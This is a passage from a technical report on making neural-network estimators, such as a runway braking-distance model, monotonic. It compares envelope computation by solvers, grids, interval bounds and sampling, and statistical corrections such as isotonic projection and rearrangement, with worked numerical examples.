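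| | At (3,5) | At (7,5) |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | 5 | 5 |
| Highest output along the first input | 8, from (1,5) | 8, from (1,5) |
| Highest output along the second input | 10, from (3,3) | 7, from (7,2) |
| Larger of the two | 10 | 8 |
| Joint search | 10 | 10 |

The larger of the two separate results falls from 10 at (3,5) to 8 at (7,5), even though the first input increases and the second stays the same. It falls because the separate searches cover only the two lines through (7,5) and miss (3,3), which is lower in both inputs. The joint search covers the whole rectangle and finds it.

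Separate searches can also miss a violation. If the model's outputs at (1,5) and (7,2) were 5 as well, both searches from (7,5) would return 5 and a monitor would report no difference, although the envelope there would still be 10.

The engineer can build the joint envelope one input at a time if the second pass uses the results of the first. The first pass computes the envelope along the first input at every point, which puts 10 at (7,3). The second pass computes the envelope of that new function along the second input, which carries the 10 to (7,5). This method suits a small table whose values the engineer can store. It saves little work for a single prediction, because the first pass has to cover every relevant value of the second input.

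Checking whether a model is monotonic is easier in this respect, because comparing pairs of points that differ in one input is enough. The output falls from 10 at (3,3) to 5 at (7,3), so a check along the first input alone shows that the model is not monotonic. But that check only has to find one counterexample pair anywhere in the domain. Computing the envelope at a point requires finding the highest output among all inputs below that point, and the counterexample pair need not include it.

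### Decreasing and discrete inputs

For COMET's fuel-economy data, the requirement is a decreasing one: predicted miles per gallon should not rise with a car's weight, engine displacement or horsepower. After the engineer reverses the sign of these inputs, the cars "at or below" a given car are those at least as heavy and powerful, with engines at least as large. The upper envelope at that car is the highest mileage the model predicts for any of them with the same remaining features. The method also handles mixed requirements. If a house price should rise with the number of rooms and fall with the crime rate, the upper envelope at a house is the highest price predicted for any otherwise identical house with no more rooms and no less crime.

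Engineers should reverse the input here, not the output, because reversing the output swaps the upper and lower envelopes. Suppose a model estimates a bearing's remaining life as 400, 250 and 300 hours at vibration levels 1, 2 and 3. Life should not rise with vibration, so the correct upper envelope is 400, 300 and 300. If the engineer instead negates the outputs, takes the upper envelope and negates the result, they get 400, 250 and 250, which also never rises but is the lower envelope.

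The formulas apply unchanged to discrete inputs. The COMET paper requires each input in S to have a total order, meaning that any two of its values can be ranked. The shorter proof above requires only that every input lies at or below itself and that, if z lies at or below x and x lies at or below x′, then z lies at or below x′. The ranking of brake states used in the analysis by Ducoffe and colleagues meets both conditions, although it leaves many pairs of states unranked.

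For that network, the upper envelope at a given brake state is the longest distance the model estimates for that state or any better one, with the other inputs unchanged. The 225 states form 10,800 ranked pairs, so a state has 48 better states on average, and its envelope is the largest of about 49 outputs. If the expert did not rank two states against each other, neither directly affects the other's envelope.

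As with impossible brake states, the search should exclude input values that cannot occur. If airports reported only wetness grades 0, 1 and 4 to the hypothetical runway estimator, its outputs of 1,000, 1,100 and 1,100 m would need no correction. A solver that treated wetness as continuous would find an output of 1,200 m at wetness 2 and therefore raise the distance at grade 4 from 1,100 to 1,200 m.

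### Class probabilities and decision thresholds

The same construction works for a binary classifier, because its output is a single number, the probability of one class. For example, in Sivaraman and colleagues' heart disease data set, the predicted probability of disease should not fall as resting blood pressure or cholesterol rises.

For example, a model might give probabilities of 0.40, 0.62 and 0.45 to three patients who differ only in cholesterol, ordered from lowest to highest. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags only the second patient. The upper envelope is 0.40, 0.62, 0.62, which flags the second and third. The lower envelope is 0.40, 0.45, 0.45, which flags nobody. Both sets of decisions are monotonic because the threshold is fixed and neither envelope decreases as cholesterol rises. If the clinic used a higher threshold for patients with high cholesterol, the decisions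 might not be monotonic, because the upper envelope could flag the second patient but not the third.

An engineer could also turn the probabilities into yes-or-no decisions first and compute the envelope of those. The final decisions would be the same, but a monitor would report fewer differences. For example, only a monitor that compares probabilities would report a drop from 0.70 to 0.62, since both patients are flagged either way.

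Many classifiers compute a raw score and convert it into a probability with an S-shaped curve. The curve always rises, so the highest score and the highest probability occur at the same input. The solver can therefore maximize the score, which in a ReLU network is a piecewise linear function of the input, and ordinary code can convert the maximum into a probability afterwards.

A classifier with three or more classes has no single output to order. Taking the upper envelope of each class's probability separately raises some probabilities without lowering any, so they can sum to more than 1. The engineer therefore has to choose one ordered quantity for the requirement, such as the probability that the condition is at least moderate.

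### The edge of the operational domain

At the lowest value of a single monotonic input, B(x) contains only x, so the upper envelope equals the model's output. The upper envelope is at least this large at every higher input, so one bad output at the low edge can raise it across the whole range. If the six-point model also accepted input 0 and returned 9 there, its upper envelope would be 9 everywhere, but its lower envelope at inputs 1 to 6 would not change. The lower envelope is vulnerable to a bad output at the high edge. An output of 1 at a new input 7 would reduce it to 1 everywhere.

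Training data are often sparsest at the edges of the domain, so an engineer should look closely at the model's outputs where the inputs in S are low if they plan to use the upper envelope, or where those inputs are high if they plan to use the lower one.

The domain does not have to be a box of ranges. Excluding some combinations of inputs removes them from both B(x) and B(x′), so B(x′) still contains all of B(x).

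The ranges should include their end points. A ReLU network is continuous, so it always reaches a maximum on closed, finite ranges. Goswami and Páles work with an open interval, where a function may approach a highest value without reaching it, so they use the least upper bound instead of the maximum. They also have to assume that at least one monotonic function lies above the model. The function 1/x on inputs just above zero has no such function above it, because its outputs grow without limit as x approaches zero.

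If a sensor reading falls outside the range, pre-processing can move it to the nearest bound. Two readings that were in order before the move are still in order after it, or have become equal, so the component remains monotonic. However, its estimate no longer describes the actual reading.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof compares U(x) with U(x′), so both values must come from the same function f. Updating the model between two predictions breaks this condition. Suppose the six-point model returns 6 at input 3 through its upper envelope, and engineers then replace it with a version whose outputs are 2, 5, 5, 5, 7, 8. Each version's envelope is monotonic, but the new one returns 5 at input 4, which is lower than the 6 already issued at input 3. A model with a random element, such as a network that switches off randomly chosen neurons on each run, has the same problem from one prediction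 to the next.

The bounds of the search must stay fixed too. If the six-point search started at 1 for one prediction and at 3 for another, the component could return 6 at input 3 and 3 at input 4. The bounds can still depend on inputs outside S, because the requirement only compares cases in which those inputs are equal. For example, the upper bound could be a top speed that differs by aircraft weight.

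The maximum has to be exact as well. A solver that runs out of time at input 4 and returns the model's own output of 3 produces the same drop from 6 to 3. If the error has a known limit, so does the damage. Let m(x) be the value the solver returns, and suppose it is never above U(x) and never more than δ below it. Then

m(x) ≤ U(x) ≤ U(x′) ≤ m(x′) + δ,

so the result can fall by at most δ. If the solver can err by δ in either direction, the limit is 2δ. A requirement that tolerates a drop of 1 m can absorb an error of this kind, provided that someone has established δ.

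Two programs that implement the same formula can compute different functions, because computers round after each operation and the order of operations can change the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives an example in double-precision arithmetic with downward rounding, where 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0 but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. The paper argues that existing sound verifiers prove bounds for the full-precision network, and that these bounds may not hold for the deployed network, which rounds. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) concludes that engineers can verify a floating-point network only if they know the order of all its operations. It also notes that developers often run networks in parallel to speed them up, which can make that order hard to fix in advance.

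Because of rounding, the solver and the on-board computer may evaluate slightly different functions. The on-board computer might calculate 6.0001 at input 2, where the solver finds a maximum of exactly 6. If the component issues the larger of the two numbers, it returns 6.0001 at input 2 and 6 at input 3, and these two inputs are a small counterexample to monotonicity. Always issuing the solver's value avoids this drop, as long as the solver's arithmetic is exact. Otherwise the requirement needs a tolerance large enough to cover the rounding.

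## Computing the envelope within the time available

The upper envelope at x is the component's maximum output over all inputs at or below x, and there are infinitely many of these when inputs are continuous. A solver can find the maximum, but it may take seconds or minutes, and the time is hard to predict. Faster methods return approximate values, but only some of these methods keep the component's outputs in order, and those that don't can look equally reasonable.

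### The exact search

The equations for the neurons are the same for every prediction, so engineers can write them in advance. When an input x arrives, the component only has to restrict the search to inputs at or below x, and the solver looks for the largest output among them.

Sivaraman and colleagues point out that SMT problems built from linear inequalities and the on/off rules for ReLU neurons are decidable, so the solver will eventually reach a correct answer. The same is true of OMT, which COMET uses to find the largest output.

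A MILP solver can use the inequalities from Vidot's analysis, with one copy of the network instead of two. The constant M in those inequalities only has to exceed any value the neuron can reach for inputs at or below x, so it can often be smaller than in a search of the whole domain. The solver tracks the highest output it has found and a proven upper bound on the output, and finishes when the two meet.

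For the invented runway estimator at wetness 4, the search covers wetness z from 0 to 4. The first neuron is always on in this range and the third is always off, so only the second is undecided:

- If it is off, z is at most 2 and the output is 1000 + 100z, which reaches 1,200 m at z = 2.
- If it is on, z is at least 2 and the output is 1300 − 50z, which is also 1,200 m at z = 2 and lower after that.

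The envelope at wetness 4 is therefore 1,200 m, and the solver had to check two cases to find it. A search for an arbitrary counterexample pair needs two copies of the network over the whole range from 0 to 6. The second and third neurons are undecided in both copies, giving up to 16 combinations of neuron states, some of which are contradictory.

The difference grows quickly in larger networks because every undecided neuron doubles the number of combinations. COMET's fuel-economy network has 36 neurons. One copy has at most 2³⁶ combinations, or about 69 billion, and two copies have at most 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹. Solvers rule out most of these without examining each one, but the pair search is still much harder.

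### COMET's measurements

Sivaraman and colleagues tested COMET's envelopes on four public data sets. Besides the fuel-economy and heart-disease data, they used Boston house prices and the Adult data set, in which the predicted income level should rise with capital gains and weekly working hours.

They trained five network designs on each data set and kept the one with the lowest training error. Their appendix lists three layers of 12 neurons for the fuel economy data set and three layers of 16 for the others. They used the OMT solver OptiMathSAT. They averaged the results over three random splits into 80% training and 20% test data, except for Adult, which had one split.

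| Data set | Inputs in S | Test points in a counterexample pair | Model | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy | Weight | 6.41% | 9.33 | 9.19 |
| Fuel economy | Displacement | 52.99% | 9.33 | 9.63 |
| Fuel economy | Weight, displacement | 54.70% | 9.33 | 9.63 |
| Fuel economy | Weight, displacement, horsepower | 54.70% | 9.33 | 9.63 |
| House prices | Rooms | 7.92% | 14.37 | 14.19 |
| House prices | Crime rate | 16.50% | 14.37 | 14.02 |
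| Heart disease | Blood pressure | 74.86% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Heart disease | Cholesterol | 87.98% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Heart disease | Blood pressure, cholesterol | 98.91% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Adult | Capital gains | 1.39% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Adult | Working hours | 19.58% | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The last two columns show mean squared error (lower is better) for fuel economy and house prices, and accuracy (higher is better) for the other two data sets.

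The envelope hardly changed the quality of the predictions. The largest change was 0.35, in house prices, while the errors for that model varied by ±2.4. The test sets were also small, with about 78 cars, 101 housing records and 61 patients, judging by the percentages and counts in the appendix. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the envelope did no great harm, but not that it improved the predictions.

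Nearly 99% of the test patients belonged to a counterexample pair, but accuracy stayed at 0.85 because it changes only when a correction moves a probability across the decision threshold.

Sivaraman and colleagues also chose between the upper and lower envelope by comparing their errors on the training data. A braking component that must use the upper envelope does not have this choice, so its error could rise by more.

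Two of the figures are uncertain. Both the June 2020 and NeurIPS versions list the fuel-economy envelope's error with three monotonic inputs as 9.63 in one table and 9.33 in another. The 9.33 is probably a mistake, because that table pairs the original model's average with the envelope's spread, ±2.61. For Adult, one table in the June 2020 appendix lists a lower violation rate for capital gains than for working hours, but another lists 1,903 affected test points for capital gains and only 84 for working hours. The labels appear to be swapped in one of these tables, so the 1.39% may belong to working hours.

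On the fuel-economy data, computing the envelope added a few seconds, while finding the worst counterexample pair for a single input took 48.29 minutes on a server with a 2.2 GHz processor and 512 GB of memory. A team runs the pair search once but has to compute the envelope for every prediction. At three seconds each, about a thousand predictions take as long as one pair search.

Computation time rose slightly with more monotonic inputs and considerably with larger networks. The largest network tested had three layers of 128 neurons, and the time axis of the plot runs to 120 seconds.

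When Sivaraman and colleagues submitted the paper to NeurIPS, the reviewers' main objection was the computation time. One reviewer wrote that the solver might not finish in a reasonable time, which "sort of cancels out the formal guarantee of monotonicity". Another thought the method was mainly useful offline and guessed from the timings that the computation time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

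In the published paper, Sivaraman and colleagues argue that even a long computation is justified wherever violations cause safety, ethical or legal problems. This is persuasive for a loan decision, which can wait two minutes, but less so on an aircraft, where a late estimate may be useless. Running a solver for every prediction could also bring back the time and memory problem that led Airbus to use a network.

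### Exact answers without a solver

If every input in S is discrete, the component can compute the exact envelope by evaluating the network at each possible combination of their values at or below x and keeping the largest output.

The Airbus braking network is a good candidate because its envelope takes about 49 evaluations on average. The worst case is an aircraft with four released brakes, which takes one evaluation for each of the 225 brake states. Each evaluation needs 15 × 30 + 30 × 29 + 29 = 1,349 multiplications, so engineers know in advance that the envelope will take at most about 300,000 multiplications.

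A single continuous input in S is also manageable. When all the other inputs are fixed, a ReLU network's output is a chain of straight segments, so its maximum lies at the end of a segment. The program can start at the lowest value, calculate where the next neuron switches on or off, move there and repeat until it reaches x. For the runway estimator at wetness 5, it would evaluate wetness 0, 2, 4 and 5 and get 1,000, 1,200, 1,100 and 1,250 m, so the envelope is the largest of these, 1,250 m. In a larger network, the number of segments depends on the other inputs, so guaranteeing a deadline requires a proven limit on that number.

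### Grids and samples

When S contains several continuous inputs, the simplest approximation is a fixed grid. The component evaluates the network at every grid point at or below x, keeping the inputs outside S at their values in x, and takes the largest output. The table shows this method and two others for the runway estimator, with grid points at wetness 0, 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6.

| Wetness x | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
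|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | 1,200 | 1,150 | 1,100 | 1,250 |
| Exact upper envelope | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,250 |
| Grid maximum | 1,150 | 1,150 | 1,150 | 1,175 |
| Larger of grid maximum and model output | 1,200 | 1,150 | 1,150 | 1,250 |
| Interval bound | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 | 1,700 |

The grid maximum is monotonic because raising x can only add grid points to the comparison. However, the peak at wetness 2 falls between two grid points, so the result there is 50 m below the model's own output, and underestimating braking distance is dangerous.

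Repairing this by issuing the model's output whenever it is higher than the grid maximum would break the guarantee. At wetness 2, the component would issue the model's 1,200 m. At wetness 3, the model and the grid maximum both give 1,150 m, so the result would fall by 50 m. This happens because 2 is not on the grid, so the value at 3 leaves out the model's output at 2.

Adding a constant margin works better. Suppose engineers have proved that the estimate never rises by more than 150 m per unit of wetness, and they use a grid spacing of 0.1. Every input is less than 0.1 above some grid point, so its output exceeds the output at that point by at most 15 m. The grid maximum plus 15 m is never below the exact envelope, and it is monotonic because the margin is the same everywhere. If S contains several inputs, the margin is the sum of their individual margins.

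The number of evaluations per prediction rises steeply with the number of inputs. A spacing of 0.1 over a range of 6 gives 61 values per input. Two such inputs need up to 3,721 evaluations, and three need up to 226,981.

Random sampling cannot guarantee monotonicity if the component draws new points for each prediction. If the peak that determines the envelope occupies 1% of the range below x, a hundred random points miss it with a probability of about 37%. The component could find the peak at one input, miss it at a higher one and issue a lower value there. Drawing more points makes this rarer but cannot rule it out.

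If the component uses the same random points every time, they form an irregular grid and the maximum over them is monotonic again, as long as it still leaves out the model's own output at x. Saks and Seshadhri describe the same problem in a method for repairing data in *Local Property Reconstruction and Monotonicity*. If the method always includes x in its own sample, it may give x a high value that a separate sample for a higher point misses. They therefore exclude x from its own sample in certain cases.

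### Bounds over the whole box

Another option is to calculate a number that the network's output cannot exceed anywhere at or below x. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024) describe in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, a paper on a verification tool from the French research organisation CEA. The calculation carries ranges through the network instead of single numbers:

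- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- Multiplying [a, b] by a positive weight multiplies both ends, and a negative weight also swaps them.
- ReLU([a, b]) = [ReLU(a), ReLU(b)]

For the runway estimator at wetness 4, the three neurons have output ranges of [0, 4], [0, 2] and [0, 0]. Interval arithmetic therefore gives an upper bound of 1000 + 100·4 − 150·0 + 200·0 = 1,400 m. This is 200 m above the exact envelope because the calculation combines the first neuron's value at wetness 4 with the second neuron's value at wetness 2 or below. Lemesle and colleagues give a smaller example of the same weakness. If x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives x − x a range from −2 to 2, although the answer is always 0.

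The bound is monotonic because raising x widens the input ranges, and each rule turns wider ranges into ranges at least as wide, so the upper end of the result cannot fall. The bound is also never below the model's output, and it takes only about twice as much computation as an ordinary evaluation. However, at wetness 6 the bound is 2,000 m, while the exact envelope is 1,400 m, and the excess tends to grow with every layer of a deeper network.

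Interval bounds can also save work in the exact method. If the bound at x equals the model's output, the envelope must equal both, so the component can skip the solver. This happens at wetness 2, where all three are 1,200 m.

Verification tools use tighter bounds, but a tighter bound isn't necessarily monotonic. PyRAT includes its own version of DeepPoly, a method that replaces each undecided neuron with straight-line limits. The lower limit on the neuron's output is 0 if the range of its total y extends further below zero than above it, and y if the range extends further above.

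This choice matters for the second neuron of the runway estimator, where y = z − 2. At wetness 3.9, y ranges from −2 to 1.9, so the lower limit is 0 and the bound on the estimate is 1,390 m. At wetness 4.5, y ranges from −2 to 2.5, so the lower limit is z − 2, which cancels much of the first neuron's rise and reduces the bound to 1,300 m. Both bounds are correct, since the exact envelope is 1,200 m at both inputs, but a component that output these bounds as its estimates would give a distance 90 m shorter for the wetter runway.

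Engineers can use tighter bounds safely if they divide the operational domain into small, fixed cells and compute a bound for each one before deployment. In operation, the component takes the largest stored bound among the cells that contain an input at or below x. Raising x can only add cells, so the result is monotonic whatever method produced the bounds, including an exact solver that takes a week to run.

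With exact bounds and cells one unit wide, the runway component would issue 1,250 m at wetness 4.5, where the exact envelope is 1,200 m, because that cell extends to 5. Storage is difficult because the cells must also cover the inputs outside S, whose values are unknown before the prediction. Five inputs with ten cells each make 100,000 boxes, and 15 inputs make 10¹⁵.

### Specialised verifiers

COMET used a general-purpose solver. Lemesle and colleagues say such methods require a lot of computation, and they list newer tools that combine bounds with branch and bound, which splits a box into smaller ones whenever the bound for that box is too loose. One of these tools, alpha-beta-CROWN, won the annual verification competition every year from 2021 to 2024, and PyRAT came second in 2024.

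Many of these tools answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output can exceed 1,500 m anywhere in a box. The component can find the envelope by repeatedly halving the range of possible answers. If the estimate lies between 1,000 and 2,000 m, ten questions identify the smallest whole number of metres that the output never exceeds at or below x. This number is the exact envelope rounded up, so it is monotonic too. However, a verifier may also return "unknown", as PyRAT does when its bounds are too loose to settle the question. The component then has the same problem as after a timeout.

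In the competition, these tools handle much larger networks than COMET did. The largest Collins bearing network has about 70 times as many neurons as COMET's largest test network, which had 384. But the competition's monotonicity properties are local, while an envelope search may cover everything from the bottom of the operational domain up to x, which usually leaves many more neurons undecided. A verifier that handles a bearing network in the competition may therefore be too slow to compute that network's envelope, especially on an aircraft's own computer.

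### Using the model's outputs alone

A solver needs the network's weights. If a supplier provides only a program that returns outputs, the component has to compute the envelope from those outputs. Computer scientists have studied this problem under the name monotonicity reconstruction.

*Property-Preserving Data Reconstruction* (Ailon, Chazelle and colleagues, 2008) describes an algorithm for reading a list of n numbers that should be in ascending order but contains errors. The algorithm, called a filter, sits between the list and its user. For each request, it looks up some of the entries and returns a value, and all the values it returns are in order. It changes only slightly more than twice as many entries as necessary. The number of lookups per request grows roughly as (log n)², so it stays relatively small even for very long lists.

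With d inputs of n values each, the dominant term grows as (log n)^(4d − 2). For n = 1,024, the base-2 logarithm is 10, so leaving out the other factors, the term gives 100 lookups for one input, a million for two and 10 billion for three. A complete grid has 1,024, about a million and about a billion points, respectively. At this resolution, the filter has no advantage beyond one input. It does have an advantage on much finer grids. With a million values for each of two inputs, the term is about 64 million, against a trillion grid points.

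This filter has to store its past answers, because each new one must be consistent with them. Its value at an input can depend on which requests came first, and a restart that erased the stored answers would remove the guarantee. Saks and Seshadhri avoid this with a local filter. Engineers choose one random seed in advance, and the filter's answer then depends only on the input. Two computers with the same seed and the same model return the same values without communicating. The result is monotonic for every seed, and the time per request is still log n raised to a power that grows with d.

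Both filters are designed to change as few values as possible and may lower an output as well as raise it, so neither computes an envelope. Gergatsouli, Lucier and Tzamos (2020), in *Black-box Methods for Restoring Monotonicity*, mention the upper envelope as the natural solution but reject it because it takes too many evaluations. Their method preserves the average output, to within a chosen loss, over a known distribution of inputs, rather than minimizing the number of changed values.

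With one input, the method visits the possible values in random order and gives each the number closest to the model's output that keeps the results nondecreasing. In the earlier six-point model, with outputs 2, 6, 3, 3, 7, 8, if input 2 comes before inputs 3 and 4, it keeps its 6 and the other two rise to 6, which produces the upper envelope. If input 3 or 4 comes first, input 2 falls to 3, which produces the lower envelope. The second case is twice as likely, so the average over all orders equals the model's own average. This is reasonable when average quality matters, but a braking component would have a two-in-three chance of shortening its estimate at input 2 from 6 to 3.

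The saving is large when there are only a few inputs. With d inputs and a permitted loss of ε on a scale from 0 to 1, a full grid takes (d/ε)^d evaluations, while their method takes on the order of (log(d/ε))^d. For three inputs and a loss of 0.01, the grid takes 27 million evaluations and their method takes about 560, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors.

The exponential growth with d is unavoidable for this kind of method. Gergatsouli and colleagues prove that if a method never exceeds the upper envelope and makes too few evaluations, there are functions with an average near 1 for which it must either break the order or return values with an average near 0. *Lower Bounds for Local Monotonicity Reconstruction from Transitive-Closure Spanners* (Bhattacharyya, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2012) shows that the number of lookups the local filter makes is also close to the minimum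 for filters that choose all their lookups in advance. For d two-valued inputs, such a filter needs at least on the order of 2^(0.162d)/d lookups. This expression is below 1 for 15 inputs and about 750 for 100, so the bound is of little use for networks with few inputs.

These limits do not apply to a solver, which can use the weights to rule out whole regions. But Lemesle and colleagues note that computing a ReLU network's exact range of outputs is NP-complete. No known method, including a solver, is fast for every such problem.

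### When the time runs out

A component with a deadline needs a value to issue if the solver hasn't finished. The upper bound proven by the unfinished search is never below the exact envelope, but issuing it can break the monotonic order of the outputs.

For example, the exact envelope might be 5 at an input x and 6 at a higher input x′. If time runs out at x when the solver has found an output of 5 but has only proved that no output exceeds 8, the component issues 8. If the search finishes at x′, the component issues 6.

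| | At x | At x′ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact envelope | 5 | 6 |
| Solver's result | Timeout, limit of 8 | Finished, 6 |
| Issued value | 8 | 6 |

Neither value is too low, but the output falls by 2 when the input rises. The component has created a counterexample pair that is absent from the exact envelope. If the timing also depends on what else the computer is doing, the output at x could be 8 on one run and 5 on another, so the component would not compute a fixed function. Limiting the number of solver steps instead of the time makes the function fixed, but its output can still fall as the input rises, because the search at x may need more steps than the search at x′.

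Returning the same high constant after every timeout doesn't fix the order. If the constant is 10, the component issues 10 and 6. The switch between methods causes the wrong order, so the decision to switch must not depend on whether a particular search finishes.

Engineers can use the interval bound for every prediction and give up the tighter value. They can also divide the domain in advance, using exact values for wetness up to 4, for example, and interval bounds above 4. The envelope stays monotonic because once an input is high enough for the looser method, every higher input uses it too, and switching from exact values to looser bounds can only raise the result further. Putting the looser bounds at the low end could make the envelope drop at the boundary. The exact computation still needs a proven time limit.

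Gergatsouli and colleagues cap the number of evaluations in their one-input method in a way that preserves monotonicity. The method repeatedly narrows the interval that contains x and keeps a lowest and highest permitted value for that interval. If it reaches the cap, it assigns the lowest permitted value to every point left in the interval. Inputs that end in the same interval therefore get the same answer, whichever one the user asked about. An ordinary solver timeout does not coordinate predictions in this way.

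### Rounding in each method

Interval bounds and grids are easier to protect against rounding than solver results. If one number is no larger than another, it is still no larger after both are rounded in the same way. Each step of the interval calculation therefore stays monotonic without a tolerance, and so does the final bound, as long as the program performs the operations in the same order every time.

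Rounding errors could still put the computed bound slightly below the network's output. Lemesle and colleagues prevent this in PyRAT by rounding the lower end of each range down and the upper end up, so that the range always contains the exact mathematical result. This mode runs only on CPUs, not GPUs, and users can switch it off to save time. An engineer who relies on the bound for safety has to keep it on and make sure that the bound also accounts for rounding in the network itself.

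Taking the maximum over a grid adds no rounding because it returns one of the computed values unchanged. The network must return exactly the same output each time it evaluates the same grid point with the same other inputs, and parallel hardware may not guarantee this.

MILP solvers usually work in floating-point arithmetic and accept small violations of their constraints, and a large M can magnify the resulting errors. Suppose a solver accepts 0.00001 as 0 for an on/off variable a, and M is 10,000. The constraint z ≤ M·a then allows a neuron that should be off to have an output of 0.1, which later weights may enlarge. Reducing M to 100 lowers the possible error to 0.001.

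The component could evaluate the deployed network at the input where the solver found its maximum and issue that output instead. This removes the false 0.1, but the solver may have rejected a slightly better input because of rounding. Two results can therefore still be in the wrong order by a small amount, which the requirement's tolerance has to cover.

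## Choosing the corrected value and knowing its effect on error

When the monitor finds a difference, the component can output the envelope's value or that of another monotonic function close to the model. Statisticians have compared several such functions, because curves fitted to noisy data often break an order that the real quantity obeys. The corrections differ in how far they move the model's output, whether they can make its errors worse, and which way they err.

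### Five corrections of the same model

The six-point model outputs 2, 6, 3, 3, 7, 8. Only the outputs at inputs 2, 3 and 4 are in the wrong order.

| Correction | Issued values | What it minimises | What it needs to know at x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper envelope | 2, 6, 6, 6, 7, 8 | Every increase, if no output may go down | Largest output at or below x |
| Lower envelope | 2, 3, 3, 3, 7, 8 | Every decrease, if no output may go up | Smallest output at or above x |
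| Midpoint of the envelopes | 2, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 7, 8 | The largest change | Both of the above |
| Isotonic projection | 2, 4, 4, 4, 7, 8 | The sum of squared changes | All outputs on a grid, with weights |
| Rearrangement | 2, 3, 3, 6, 7, 8 | Nothing else: it keeps the same outputs and sorts them | All outputs on a grid |

With one input, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes the isotonic projection by averaging neighbours that are in the wrong order. The 6 and the first 3 both become 4.5. This is more than the next 3, so the algorithm averages all three values and gets 4.

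One source of rearrangement is *Improving Point and Interval Estimates of Monotone Functions by Rearrangement* by Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2008). With several inputs, they sort the outputs along one input, then sort the result along the next. The final function is monotonic in every input but can depend on the sorting order, so they suggest averaging the results of different orders.

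The component can compute the envelopes and their midpoint one query at a time by searching the model's outputs above x, below x, or both. It needs no record of the values it issued for other inputs. Projection is harder to compute this way. *Bayesian Monotone Regression Using Gaussian Process Projection* (Lin and Dunson, 2013) gives a formula for a single input x. It averages the model's output over each interval that contains x, takes the highest average for each right-hand end, and then takes the lowest of those. The result can depend on outputs far from x on both sides, and a solver that searches for a maximum doesn't supply the averages.

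The projection also depends on the weight of each point. If input 2 counted twice in the six-point model, the average would be (6 + 6 + 3 + 3)/4 = 4.5 instead of 4. Engineers therefore have to fix the grid and the weights before deployment, whereas the envelopes depend only on the model and the domain.

A component can still use projection by evaluating the whole grid for every prediction, with the inputs outside S held at their current values. For a single input in S, this takes little compute because the averaging time is proportional to the number of grid points. In *Correcting an estimator of a multivariate monotone function with isotonic regression*, Westling, van der Laan and Carone (2018) list a specialised algorithm for two inputs. They knew of none for three or more, and suggest a general-purpose optimiser for those cases. Between grid points, the component has to interpolate the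 corrected values, because using the model's own output there could break the order again.

Solving a smaller projection for each query is risky. Bonakdarpour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction Rule Reshaping*, correct a trained model at a set of test records. For each record, their method varies one input in S at a time and projects the resulting outputs, and the problems for different records are independent. With two inputs in S, the answers can conflict. Suppose the model outputs 5 at (1,1), (2,1) and (1,2), but 0 at (2,2):

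- The problem for (1,1) contains only outputs of 5, so that point keeps its 5.
- The problem for (2,1) contains (2,2), whose 0 pulls the result below 5.

The issued value now decreases from (1,1) to (2,1), although the model's outputs at those points were in the correct order. The constraints hold within each problem, but values issued from two different problems can violate them. An accuracy test would be unlikely to reveal this because test records rarely differ in just one input.

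### The ranking depends on the truth

Suppose the true values at the six inputs are 2, 3, 3.5, 4, 7 and 8. The model's errors are then 0, 3, −0.5, −1, 0 and 0, and its mean squared error is 10.25/6 = 1.71. The upper envelope's errors are 3, 2.5 and 2 at inputs 2, 3 and 4 and 0 elsewhere, so its mean squared error is 19.25/6 = 3.21, nearly double the model's. The first row of the table shows the results for all five. The other rows keep the same model and change only the true values at inputs 2, 3 and 4.

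| True values at 2, 3, 4 | Model | Upper | Lower | Midpoint | Isotonic | Rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3.5, 4 | 1.71 | 3.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 4, 4.5, 5 | 1.71 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 5.5, 6, 6.5 | 3.58 | 0.08 | 4.58 | 1.21 | 2.08 | 2.58 |
| 3, 3.5, 6 | 3.04 | 2.54 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.04 |

Each correction ranks first in at least one row, though the lower envelope and the projection tie for first in the top row. The upper envelope does well if the model's low outputs are wrong, and the lower envelope does well if its high output is wrong. We cannot tell which is the case from the model's outputs alone.

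Chernozhukov and colleagues similarly find that rearrangement tends to be closer to the true function when that function is steep, and projection when it is flat. The table shows the same pattern, with rearrangement closer when the truth jumps from 3.5 to 6 and projection closer when it rises slowly.

In every row, neither projection nor rearrangement has a larger mean squared error than the model. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove this for rearrangement whenever the truth is monotonic, and note that the same holds for projection. If the truth is constant, rearrangement leaves the mean squared error unchanged, while projection reduces it by the mean squared change it makes to the model's outputs, a result that appears in *The monotone part of Chatterjee's rank correlation* (2026). In the six-point model, this reduction is (4 + 1 + 1)/6 = 1.

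Neither the envelopes nor their midpoint has such a guarantee. If one false peak comes before a long flat stretch where the model is right, the midpoint raises every point of that stretch by half the peak's height. The midpoint's total squared error exceeds the model's once more than three such points follow the peak.

The guarantee for projection and rearrangement applies to the average error over the grid, weighted as in the correction, but the mix of inputs in operation may be different. Suppose the true value is 3 at inputs 2, 3 and 4, and 95% of queries are at inputs 3 and 4, where the model is right. The other 5% are at input 2, where the model is wrong by 3, so its mean squared error is 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. The projection is wrong by 1 on every query, so its mean squared error is 1.

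### Bounds that hold for any monotonic truth

Some guarantees don't depend on which inputs occur most often. Let g be the true function, and suppose it is monotonic and the model is within ε of it everywhere in the operational domain. For any z at or below x,

f(z) ≤ g(z) + ε ≤ g(x) + ε.

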